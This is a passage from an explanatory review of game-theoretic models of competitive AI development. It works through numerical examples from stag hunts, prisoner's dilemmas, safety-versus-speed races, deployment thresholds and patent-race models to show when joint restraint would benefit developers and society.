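and a stag hunt if the inequality is reversed. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, so that accelerating alone is worth an extra 2. Baseline development by both gives each country 6. If c is 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone, and both accelerate and get 5. If c is 3, accelerating alone yields only 5, so mutual baseline development is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, although it yields only 3.

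Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, so despite its title their report doesn't conclude that every race to general AI is a prisoner's dilemma. Deadlock cannot occur in their model, because mutual acceleration leaves both countries' chances of winning at one half and costs each of them c. It would become possible if people benefited from getting the technology sooner. The report also assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and acknowledges that changing this would change the game. (When the countries choose repeatedly, their returns from ordinary AI along the way also affect whether cooperation is stable.)

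### Dasdan's five conditions

Dasdan offers a checklist for diagnosing what he calls a "structural tragedy", with any number of actors:

1. Several actors decide independently, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays each actor more, whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would be better off if all showed restraint than if all sought an advantage.
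5. Structural barriers, such as the lack of a central authority or the difficulty of monitoring, stand in the way of enforcing restraint.

Conditions 3 and 4 guarantee that universal racing is the only equilibrium and that universal restraint dominates it. Dasdan proves that the converse holds when the actors are identical. When they differ, racing can be the only equilibrium even though it isn't a dominant strategy for everyone. In the shared-disaster example, suppose A thinks q is 5 percent and B thinks it is 20 percent. A will race whatever B does. B would pause if A did, but knows that A won't, so B races too. By their own estimates, both end up worse off than if they had both paused.

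Developers can also differ in their chances of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country that expects its rival to join a moratorium will join too if the harm C from losing control of the technology is large enough:

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, s is the chance that a racing country keeps control, B measures how much racing alone improves a country's odds, and P_lose is a country's chance of losing when both countries make the same choice. Suppose W is 0.8, s is 0.9 and racing alone doubles a country's odds. A frontrunner with a 30 percent chance of losing will join if C is at least 0.2, but a laggard with a 70 percent chance will join only if C is at least 1.8. The laggard is harder to persuade because it has more to gain from improving its odds.

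Dasdan's fourth condition is the Pareto test. The hardest objection to it for AI is that the winner may take everything, so a developer that expects to win might prefer the race to shared restraint. Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would harm the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that even a decisive lead may be temporary because rivals can copy, steal or rediscover the technology.

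In the example, when q is 5 percent, a developer that puts its chance of winning a two-way race at 90 percent values that race at 3.67, so it would refuse a pause unless its rival compensated it. The rival values the race at −6.97 and would gain enough from a pause to do so. Without transfers, a developer will prefer the race if it puts its chance of winning above 62 percent, so uncertainty about the winner supports Dasdan's case only if no developer is that confident. The shared danger is a stronger reply, because when q is above 10 percent, even a developer certain of winning would prefer a mutual pause.

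But the danger that supports condition 4 also weakens condition 3. If the technology is dangerous enough that even a developer certain to win would prefer a pause, no developer gains by racing alone. In the example with evenly matched developers, both conditions hold only between 3.2 and 10 percent. A temporary lead has a similar effect. If it halves the prize to 5, mutual racing becomes inefficient above about 0.6 percent, but racing stops being a dominant strategy above 5.3 percent. Dasdan recognises that the AI race may be an assurance problem, and describes the case for conditions 3 and 4 as informal.

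Dasdan also says that the defence of condition 4 depends on two empirical claims. The first is that catastrophe is probable and severe enough to outweigh even a winner-take-all prize. The paper gives no estimates of its own for this. The second, which Dasdan considers more tenuous, is that developers take this danger into account when they decide. If developers facing a 20 percent danger believe it is 2 percent, they will think they are in a deadlock and see no reason to negotiate. Dasdan suggests that such a race might still waste money on duplicated research and bidding for staff, but concedes that duplicated spending is inefficient only if all the participants would prefer coordinated investment.

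### From compulsion to assurance

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is not enough, even if everyone believes it. At q = 5 percent, a developer that knows its rival has paused still gains 5 by racing. An agreement will hold only if penalties or some other change to the payoffs more than offset that gain.

In a stag hunt, a developer wants to keep the agreement as long as it expects its rival to do the same. What it needs is assurance. Let r be the probability it assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint is the better choice when r is greater than

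(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

At q = 20 percent this comes to 5.6/15.6, so a developer should pause if it is more than 36 percent confident that its rival will pause. At q = 11 percent it needs to be 86 percent confident, although the game is still a stag hunt. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to race or pause, it should race whenever q is below about 16 percent.

This calculation suggests that Ash's worry about losing matters more than the essay allows. The loser's payoff affects how much assurance a developer needs, even though, as the essay correctly observes, it does not affect q*. If losing to a safe rival meant a loss of 40 instead of 4, a developer at q = 20 percent would need to be 67 percent confident, up from 36 percent.

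Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it trusted the other not to. They accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But they argue that a technology that powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, threaten any state that lost control of it, and concentrate power dangerously within the state that built it.

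They also show how easily trust can fail. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. If the United States cared only about its own survival, it would build superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. But a large gap between the two equilibria does not guarantee such a low threshold. At q = 11 percent in the earlier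 example, mutual racing leaves each developer 7.2 worse off than a mutual pause, but racing alone leaves a developer only 1 worse off, so each needs high confidence that the other will pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) has a similar problem. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. They then lower P to 1 because racing increases catastrophic risks, and lower T to 3 because theft or sabotage by rivals could stop the winner from dominating. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. Racing has the same payoff as restraint if the rival holds back and a higher payoff if the rival races, so a developer with any doubt about its rival should race. They make a better argument outside the matrix, which is that racing makes the opponent more likely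 to race, so a state that treats a race as inevitable may bring it about.

In a prisoner's dilemma, showing that mutual restraint is better for both developers is enough to show that the equilibrium is inefficient. A stag hunt has a second equilibrium, mutual restraint, which the developers may reach unaided, so someone who wants to intervene also needs evidence that they are racing or are likely to. But the intervention can be milder in a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment devices, which change a state's payoffs, from verification, which leaves the payoffs alone and shows each side what the other is doing. They suggest that verification might only have to create the initial trust, which would then grow as states saw one another keep the agreement.

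Even so, inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can reveal military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman cite research attributing the rarity of arms-control treaties to this trade-off. They expect the trade-off to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because the huge data centres it would probably require are visible from outside. Verification would be harder if developers learned to spread the work over many small sites.

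There is some experimental evidence that assurance matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the rate of unsafe choices did not differ significantly between groups facing a maximum risk of 60 percent and 90 percent. Both risk levels allow two equilibria, one safe and one unsafe, for players who choose one course and stick to it. In an exploratory analysis, the most robust predictor of unsafe play was an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round. We would expect this if players needed assurance, although they might also have been retaliating.

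### Many equilibria, some safer than others

Real developers choose among many degrees of caution, which can produce a range of equilibria. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each decide how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, a catastrophe strikes everyone. The danger therefore depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

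If a developer is more careful than its most reckless rival, the extra care makes it less likely to win without reducing the danger. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of recklessness, even if they value winning differently. Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium because no developer can reduce the danger by holding back alone. A lower level is also an equilibrium if no developer wants to be more reckless than that. The developer that values winning most has the strongest reason to be more reckless, so which lower levels are equilibria depends only on its preferences.

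Suppose two developers each value catastrophe at −1, winning at 0.1 and losing at 0, and the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to how unrestricted they are. If being less restricted gives a moderate competitive advantage (an exponent of 3 in Polborn's formula for the odds of winning), the safest equilibrium has a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe. If the advantage is much larger (an exponent of 30), that chance rises to 42 percent. When the advantage is large enough, the only equilibrium is for both developers to be as reckless as possible, however little they value winning.

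Polborn also finds that two competitors are generally the worst case, as long as no developer values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With more rivals, a developer that slightly loosens its safety precautions is less likely to win as a result, but it would lose just as much in a catastrophe. Merging several developers into two could therefore make the race more dangerous.

Here, assurance can move the developers from a reckless equilibrium to a safer one. Polborn notes that if they chose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, only the safest equilibrium would remain. But even that equilibrium can be Pareto-inefficient. In the example with the moderate advantage, each developer has an expected payoff of −0.02, with a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe. If both kept that chance close to zero, each would have an expected payoff of about 0.05. Assurance alone can't achieve this, because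 each would gain by being slightly less careful than the other.

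## Proving that joint restraint would help every developer

With two developers and two choices each, an analyst can compare restraint with racing by reading four payoffs from a table. If developers can choose any speed, there are too many possible outcomes to list. The analyst can instead check whether small changes from the equilibrium would benefit every developer, or work out the equilibrium and then find an outcome that every developer prefers to it. If the choice is when to release a technology, the analyst can compare when rivals would release it with when releasing it becomes worthwhile.

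### A small joint slowdown

Suppose two developers choose speeds x₁ and x₂, and their payoffs u₁ and u₂ depend on both speeds. An equilibrium is *interior* if each developer could go a little faster or a little slower than it does. Each must then be at the peak of its own payoff, given its rival's speed, so

∂u₁/∂x₁ = 0 and ∂u₂/∂x₂ = 0.

The top of a smooth peak is almost flat, so a developer at the peak that changes its speed by a small amount ε loses a negligible amount, proportional to ε².

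Now let both developers slow down by ε. Developer 1's payoff changes by approximately

−ε(∂u₁/∂x₁) − ε(∂u₁/∂x₂).

The first term, the effect of developer 1's own slowdown, is zero. If the rival's speed hurts developer 1, ∂u₁/∂x₂ is negative, so the second term is a gain. The same reasoning applies to developer 2, so both gain from a small joint slowdown, and the equilibrium is Pareto-inefficient. With more than two developers, each gains from every rival's slowdown.

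To make this argument, an analyst has to know that the developers' choices are interior and that each is worse off when its rivals go faster, but doesn't have to estimate the chance of disaster or the value of winning. Economists have used the same reasoning to explain recessions. *Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* describes economies in which everyone would gain if they all changed their behavior together, but nobody gains by changing alone.

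Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proved more generally that in almost all games with smooth payoffs, an equilibrium can be efficient only if at least one player has made an extreme choice, such as full speed or a complete stop. In one of Dubey's examples, two players together choose a point in a square. One sets the horizontal position and the other the vertical, and each wants the point to be close to its own target. Each player therefore matches its target in the direction it controls. Unless the targets line up horizontally or vertically, the resulting point lies off the line between them, and some point on that line is closer to both targets.

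### Two developers choosing their speeds

A numerical example shows how large the gain can be. Two developers each choose a speed between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is the average of the two speeds. If there is no disaster, each developer earns an amount equal to its own speed, and if there is one, both get nothing. Developer 1's expected payoff is therefore

u₁ = x₁ × [1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2].

Going faster increases what developer 1 stands to earn but lowers its chance of earning anything. The two effects balance when 1 − x₁ − x₂/2 = 0, so its best speed is 1 − x₂/2. Developer 2's best speed is 1 − x₁/2. Both conditions hold only when x₁ = x₂ = 2/3. Each developer then gets 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

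The developers' *joint optimum* is the pair of speeds that maximises their combined payoff. If s is the sum of their speeds, that payoff is s(1 − s/2), which is greatest when s = 1. If both go at speed 1/2, each gets 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent.

| Speed of each developer | Chance of disaster | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 percent | 0 |
| 2/3 (equilibrium) | 67 percent | 0.222 |
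| 1/2 (joint optimum) | 50 percent | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 33 percent | 0.222 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If developer 1 alone slows by 0.01 from the equilibrium, it loses only 0.00005 and its rival gains 0.0033, about 67 times as much. If both slow by 0.01, each gains 0.0032. But this local argument does not determine how much the developers should slow. In this example, both do better than in the race at any common speed between 1/3 and 2/3, and worse at any common speed below 1/3.

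How the developers divide the restraint also matters. Speeds of 0.6 and 0.4 also add up to 1, so they produce the same combined payoff, but the slower developer gets only 0.2 and would rather race. The joint optimum also wouldn't last by itself. If one developer keeps its speed at 1/2, the other does best by choosing 3/4, which raises its own payoff to 0.281 and cuts its rival's to 0.188.

### Where the local argument fails

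At a corner, a developer is already going as fast as it can, but it might still gain from going faster, in which case slowing down causes it a real loss. Suppose the technology in the two-developer example is less dangerous, and the chance of disaster is only 40 percent of the average speed. Both developers then go at full speed and get 0.6 each. If both slow to 0.9, each gets only 0.576, even though each benefits from the other's slowdown. Full speed is their joint optimum. If the chance of disaster is instead 60 percent of the average speed, both still choose full speed and get 0.4 each, but slowing to 0.9 would give each of them 0.414. At a corner, therefore, one has to compare each developer's loss from its own slowdown with its gain from the other's.

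The argument also fails if developers benefit from their rivals' speed. Suppose each developer in the original example learns from its rival's published research, and that this is worth half the rival's speed whether or not there is a disaster. The equilibrium speed is still 2/3, because neither developer can affect what it learns by changing its own speed. But each now gets 0.556 at the equilibrium and only 0.5 if both slow to 1/2. The race is still inefficient, but the remedy is for both to speed up to 3/4, which gives each 0.5625. Dubey's theorem would show that the equilibrium is inefficient, but not whether the developers should speed up or slow down.

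Payoffs with a kink cause a different problem. In Polborn's model, only the most reckless developer affects the danger, so a developer that shows even a little restraint alone suffers a real loss. Joint restraint can still help both developers, but one has to check this directly.

### Producing an outcome that every developer prefers

In a race where the leader takes the whole prize, a tiny change in speed can turn the loser into the winner. Payoffs then jump, and calculus is of little use. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race of this kind between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the rules are as follows:

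- Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- With probability s, where s is the winner's safety, the AI works. The winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e.
- Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

The number e, also between 0 and 1, is called *enmity*. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad to that team as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the model only requires the disaster to hurt all the teams equally, so it needn't be the end of the world. It might be an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology.

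Take two teams, and let Δ be the gap between their capabilities. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win and get almost s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the winner's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

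Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The leader gets 0.4 and the laggard gets half of that, 0.2. If both teams chose full safety, the leader would still win with the higher score. It would get 1 and the laggard would get 0.5, so both would do better than in the race. But full safety isn't an equilibrium, because if the leader were fully safe, the laggard could lower its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and get nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5.

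The same comparison works for any gap and any enmity. If the gap is smaller than the enmity, the race gives the leader Δ/e and the laggard (1 − e)Δ/e, while full safety would give them 1 and 1 − e. The leader gains from full safety, and so does the laggard unless e is 1, when it gets 0 either way. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader is already fully safe and gets the highest payoff possible. The laggard could do better only by winning, which would make the leader worse off. The race is therefore dominated exactly when the gap is smaller than the enmity.

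This result depends on which equilibrium the teams reach. When the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, every safety level for the leader from 0.2 to 0.4 is part of some equilibrium. At 0.2, the laggard takes no precautions, and the leader would lose if it were any safer. The laggard loses nothing by this because only the winner's safety matters. Armstrong and colleagues use the safest equilibrium without discussing the others. This makes the race look better, since both teams do even worse in the other equilibria. But when the gap is 0.6, for example, only the safest equilibrium is efficient.

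In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give a reason for choosing the safest equilibrium. They add luck to the model, so that the team with the higher score is more likely to win but isn't certain to. A team that is behind then has some chance of winning, which gives it a reason to care about its own safety. They prove that there is only one equilibrium in pure strategies (those that don't involve choosing at random), and that it approaches the safest equilibrium of the original model as luck disappears.

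Luck also makes teams more careful, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race. Without luck, two equally capable teams take no precautions. Under the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, these same two teams both choose a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.5 and a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 69 percent chance of winning. If the same lead gives only a 60 percent chance, both choose full safety and the race is efficient. Luck also removes the jump in payoffs, so the local argument works again whenever the teams choose a safety level between 0 and 1.

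Suppose enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A race is dominated when the gap between the two most capable teams is smaller than the enmity, which happens 75 percent of the time with two teams and 97 percent of the time with five. With two teams, the average chance of disaster is 42 percent, and a team that doesn't yet know whether it will lead has an expected payoff of 0.44. If neither team ever learned any capabilities, including its own, both would choose full safety and have an expected payoff of 0.75, so before the race both would agree to stay ignorant.

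### Comparing deployment thresholds

Developers also have to decide when to release what they have built. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who can each deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy is the leader and the other becomes the follower. V is what the technology is worth if it works, π is the probability that it works, and I is the leader's cost of deploying it. The follower gets a share S of the value. If the technology fails, each player loses D. The payoffs are:

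- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The player is indifferent when

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π].

D doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the cost is 10, the technology works with probability 0.8 and each player loses 100 in a disaster. Leading is worth 0.8V − 20 − 10 and following is worth −20, so a player prefers to lead once V exceeds 12.5. If each player lost 1,000 in a disaster, both payoffs would be lower by 180 and the threshold would still be 12.5. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace. The possible disaster then lowers only the payoff from striking, so a worse disaster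 makes a first strike less attractive.

At V = 12.5, both players get −20, whereas each would get 0 if nobody deployed. Leading doesn't break even until V reaches 37.5. In general the break-even value is

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the *suicide region*. Within it, the leader expects to lose from deployment and the follower expects to lose even more, so both would be better off if neither deployed. The region grows with D, because a worse disaster raises the break-even value but does not change the racing threshold. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a University of Chicago working paper, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving general AI has a negative expected value.

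Tan then introduces a planner who adds the two payoffs together. The planner counts the expected disaster twice, once for each player, and deploys only when V exceeds

[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π,

which is 62.5 in the example. Tan calls this the social optimum, but the planner leaves out everyone except the two players, so the standard is their joint payoff.

Deploying below the planner's threshold is not always Pareto-inefficient. At V = 50, the leader gets 10 and the follower gets −20. Their combined payoff is negative, but the leader would be worse off if nobody deployed. Between 37.5 and the planner's threshold, joint restraint helps both developers only if the follower can pay the leader to wait. Below 37.5, it helps both without any payment.

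The planner's figure is also a break-even point and may not be the best time to deploy. A planner who expected V or π to rise would often wait longer. Tan proves that racers deploy too early only when the follower's share is close to zero. If the follower got 45 percent in the example, the racing threshold would be 125, and the players would wait longer than the planner.

Tan concludes that the size of a shared disaster cannot deter anyone from racing by comparing the leader's payoff with the follower's, which assumes that somebody is about to deploy. At V = 20, leading is worth −14 and following is worth −20, so a player that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first. But if it expects its rival to wait, it gets 0 by waiting too and has no reason to deploy. This is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the model describes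 a race already under way, but accepts that a leader would go back to weighing the disaster if it could verify that its rival was unable to deploy. The suicide region is therefore good evidence that deployment would be inefficient, but weaker evidence that it will happen.

If each player thinks itself the safer one, the expected loss from disaster no longer cancels out when it compares leading with following, and both have a reason to deploy sooner. Suppose each believes its own technology would work with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Following now seems to carry an expected loss of 30 instead of 20. Leading is at least as good as following even when the technology is worth nothing, and a larger D makes leading even more attractive. The two players' beliefs contradict each other, but by either player's own estimate, both would be better off if neither deployed.

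### When the developers are unequal

When developers differ, a common speed limit can leave one of them worse off than the race would. Suppose developer 1 in the two-developer example is more careful, so that the chance of disaster is 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂. In equilibrium, developer 1 goes at 0.833 and gets 0.278, while developer 2 goes at 0.556 and gets 0.185. A speed limit of 1/2 would give each of them 0.25, which is worse for developer 1. If each instead cut its speed by a quarter, both would gain, getting 0.313 and 0.208. The local argument still holds, since a small cut by both helps both, but it doesn't justify a common speed limit.

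A leader may also object to a pause because its rival could catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. A state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk and win. Before that, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker and safer version. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is again enmity.

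Suppose the leader is at the second level and the laggard is at the first. Each has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level in any period. Enmity is 0.6. The weaker version wins 45 percent of the time, causes a disaster 5 percent of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. Deploying the most powerful version has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. Under these assumptions, the leader deploys the weaker version while the laggard waits, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. The table compares this equilibrium with two possible agreements.

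| | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | −0.117 | −0.597 | 8 percent |
| **Neither deploys until one reaches the third level** | −0.129 | −0.471 | 0 |
| **The leader may deploy while ahead, but neither may if they are level** | −0.109 | −0.589 | 7 percent |

A complete pause eliminates the danger, but it also gives the laggard a 21 percent chance of winning, so the leader would rather race. The laggard gains about ten times what the leader loses, so it could compensate the leader for agreeing to pause if it had some means of doing so. Even without compensation, the agreement in the last row makes both better off, because it lets the leader use its advantage and binds the two states only once they are level. The race is therefore Pareto-inefficient, although comparing it with a complete pause, the most obvious form of restraint, would not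 prove this.

Making the technology safer isn't a substitute for an agreement of this kind. Suppose the two states are already level, and research cuts the danger of the most powerful version from 34 to 33 percent. At 34 percent, the safest equilibrium is for both to deploy the weaker version, with a 9 percent chance of disaster. At 33 percent, each state would switch to the powerful version even if its rival did not, so the chance of disaster rises to 35 percent and each state's payoff falls from −0.36 to −0.54. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it stops being a problem once the powerful version is safe enough that states would deploy it anyway.

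Sometimes the laggard is the one that does worse by holding back. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose unless it deploys now, and deploying gives it a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. With enmity at 0.6, deploying is worth −0.5 to the laggard and accepting defeat is worth −0.6, so it deploys, and the leader's payoff falls from 0 to −0.38. In general, such a laggard will deploy if its enmity, multiplied by the chance that deploying ends in a win or a disaster, is greater than the chance of disaster.

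Stafford and colleagues find that a hostile and fairly capable laggard can make a lopsided race more dangerous than a close one. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better, so the danger falls. If there is less enmity or the technology is weaker, the laggard stays out of the race until it catches up, and the danger then rises. A pause that narrows the gap could therefore make the rest of the race safer or more dangerous.

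In the last example, holding back would leave the laggard 0.1 worse off and the leader 0.38 better off, so both could gain if the leader gave the laggard something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain of this sort, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. They show that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

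## Comparing private, joint and social incentives

An agreement that benefits every developer can still leave a race too fast for everyone else, or make it too slow. An analyst therefore has to compare both the equilibrium speed and the developers' joint optimum with the social optimum, the speed that maximises the total welfare of developers, users and bystanders.

A developer that speeds up can take some of the prize from its rivals, put both rivals and bystanders in more danger, and give users a product that is worth more to them than they pay for it. These effects are all externalities. The harms to rivals and bystanders lead the developer to go too fast, while the benefit it can't charge users for leads it to go too slowly. The effects on rivals account for the gap between the equilibrium and the joint optimum, and the effects on bystanders and users account for the gap between the joint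 optimum and the social optimum.

### Duplicated effort in patent races

Economists first studied these gaps in patent races, where the technology itself is harmless. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, several identical firms each make a single investment at the start. A larger investment makes early success more likely, but luck still decides the date, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If V is the value of the prize, h the firm's own rate of success, a the combined rate of its rivals and r the rate at which it discounts the future, its expected profit is

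Vh / (h + a + r) − the cost of its investment.

A firm that invests more is more likely to win, partly because the invention arrives sooner and partly because a rival is less likely to get there first. Only the earlier arrival benefits the firms as a group. Each firm counts both effects, so each invests more than would be best for the group.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, discount the future at 10 percent a year, and must pay 100h² for a success rate of h. At their joint optimum, each spends 4, the expected wait for the invention is 30 months, and each makes a profit of 36. In the race, each spends 12.3, the expected wait falls to 17 months, and each makes 31.5. Racing raises the present value of the prize from 80 to 87.5 and the firms' combined spending from 8 to 24.6. Much of the extra money pays for research that the winner's success makes worthless.

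Loury also found that too many firms can enter. A new entrant counts its whole chance of winning as a gain, although much of that chance comes at the expense of firms already in the race. As more firms join, each invests less, but the invention still arrives sooner. In the example, a third firm would cut each firm's spending to 10.5 and the expected wait to 12 months.

*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) replaces most of the up-front cost in Loury's model with a running cost that firms pay until one succeeds. More competition then makes each firm spend more, because a rival's early success also cuts short the firm's own spending. Loury's conclusions that firms invest too much and that too many enter still hold.

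Those conclusions assume that the prize equals the invention's value to society. If users gain more than they pay, the race can be too slow. In the example with two firms, the racing speed would be socially optimal if the invention were worth about 450 to society, or 4.5 times the prize, and too slow if it were worth more. Imitation weakens the incentive to race. If the loser could copy the invention and take 40 percent of the prize, the firms would race at the speed that is best for them jointly. If the loser could take more, they would race more slowly than that.

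Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research increases innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level". They also found that firms may do research too fast while taking too few risks. Risks here are uncertain lines of research, so the result does not imply that a fast race is safe.

### The social optimum in the two-developer example

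In the two-developer example, both developers choose speed 2/3 in the race, while their joint optimum is 1/2. Suppose that a disaster, whose chance is the average of their speeds, also costs the public 1. If s is the sum of the two speeds, total welfare (the developers' combined payoff minus the expected public loss) is

s(1 − s/2) − s/2 = (s − s²)/2.

This is greatest when s is 1/2, so the social optimum is for each developer to go at speed 1/4. The last column of the table adds a benefit to users, discussed below.

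| Speed of each developer | Developers' combined payoff | Expected public loss | Total welfare | Total welfare with users' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (race) | 0.444 | 0.667 | −0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1/2 (joint optimum) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3/8 | 0.469 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.563 |
| 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the users' gains, the race is worse than having no technology. The joint optimum is only as good as having no technology, because the public loses exactly what the developers gain. At the social optimum, each developer gets 0.188, which is less than the 0.222 it gets from racing, so the developers would refuse to go that slowly unless someone paid them. However, if both developers went at the same speed, anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, they and the public would all be better off than in the race. The race is therefore Pareto-inefficient, even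 though moving to the social optimum would not be a Pareto improvement.

If users gain as much from the technology as the developers earn, the social optimum rises from 1/4 to 3/8. At that speed, each developer gets 0.234, slightly more than in the race. Users gain 0.469 instead of 0.444, and the expected public loss falls from 0.667 to 0.375. This is a Pareto improvement on the race, so nobody needs to pay the developers to accept it.

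It may seem that a large enough benefit to users would justify racing, as it can in a patent race. In this example it can't. If users gain U for every 1 that the developers earn, the social optimum is

1/2 − 1/[4(1 + U)].

However large U becomes, this speed never rises above 1/2, because a disaster destroys the users' gains along with the developers'. Users want the developers to go faster than 1/4, but at the racing speed they too would gain from a slowdown. Someone who defends a dangerous race because people need the technology soon has to show that going faster raises the expected benefit, not just the benefit if all goes well.

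The example so far leaves out the effect of taking the prize, because each developer's earnings depend only on its own speed. Suppose a faster developer also wins customers from its rival, worth one eighth of its lead in speed. The rival loses exactly what the faster developer gains, so the joint and social optima stay the same, but the race speeds up from 2/3 to 3/4. The next table starts from this faster race and adds the neglected effects one at a time.

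| What each developer takes into account | Speed |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff, including customers won from its rival | 3/4 |
| Its own payoff, ignoring customers won from its rival | 2/3 |
| The danger to its rival as well | 1/2 |
| The danger to the public as well | 1/4 |
| The benefit to users as well | 3/8 |

The order of the steps affects their size but not the final speed. If the developers took users into account before the public, the speed would stay at 1/2, and adding the public would then lower it to 3/8. An analyst who says how much of the excess speed each effect causes therefore has to state the order.

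### Releasing a product too early or too late

Private, joint and social incentives can also differ over when to release a finished system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with a model of a single firm over two periods. The firm's AI system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns the firm 1 in each period and gives consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe one causes harm of D, and the firm pays L of this in liability.

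If the firm releases the system in the first period, it learns whether the system is safe and withdraws it if not. If the firm waits, it can run a private test in the first period, which detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one. It then releases the system in the second period if the test finds nothing and release looks worthwhile.

Suppose that the second period matters as much as the first. Early release is worth 2(1 − λ) − λL to the firm, and waiting is worth (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L if that is positive. As long as the test catches more than half of unsafe systems, the firm releases early when

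λ < 1 / (1 + βL).

For society, the benefit of a safe system is 1 + C instead of 1, and the harm from an unsafe one is D instead of L. Early release is therefore socially better when

λ < 1 / [1 + βD/(1 + C)].

The firm's choice matches society's when L = D/(1 + C). Choi and colleagues also write this condition as

(D − L)/L = C/1.

The left side is the harm to others relative to the firm's liability, and the right side is the benefit to others relative to the firm's profit. If the two ratios are equal, the firm can ignore its effects on others and still choose correctly.

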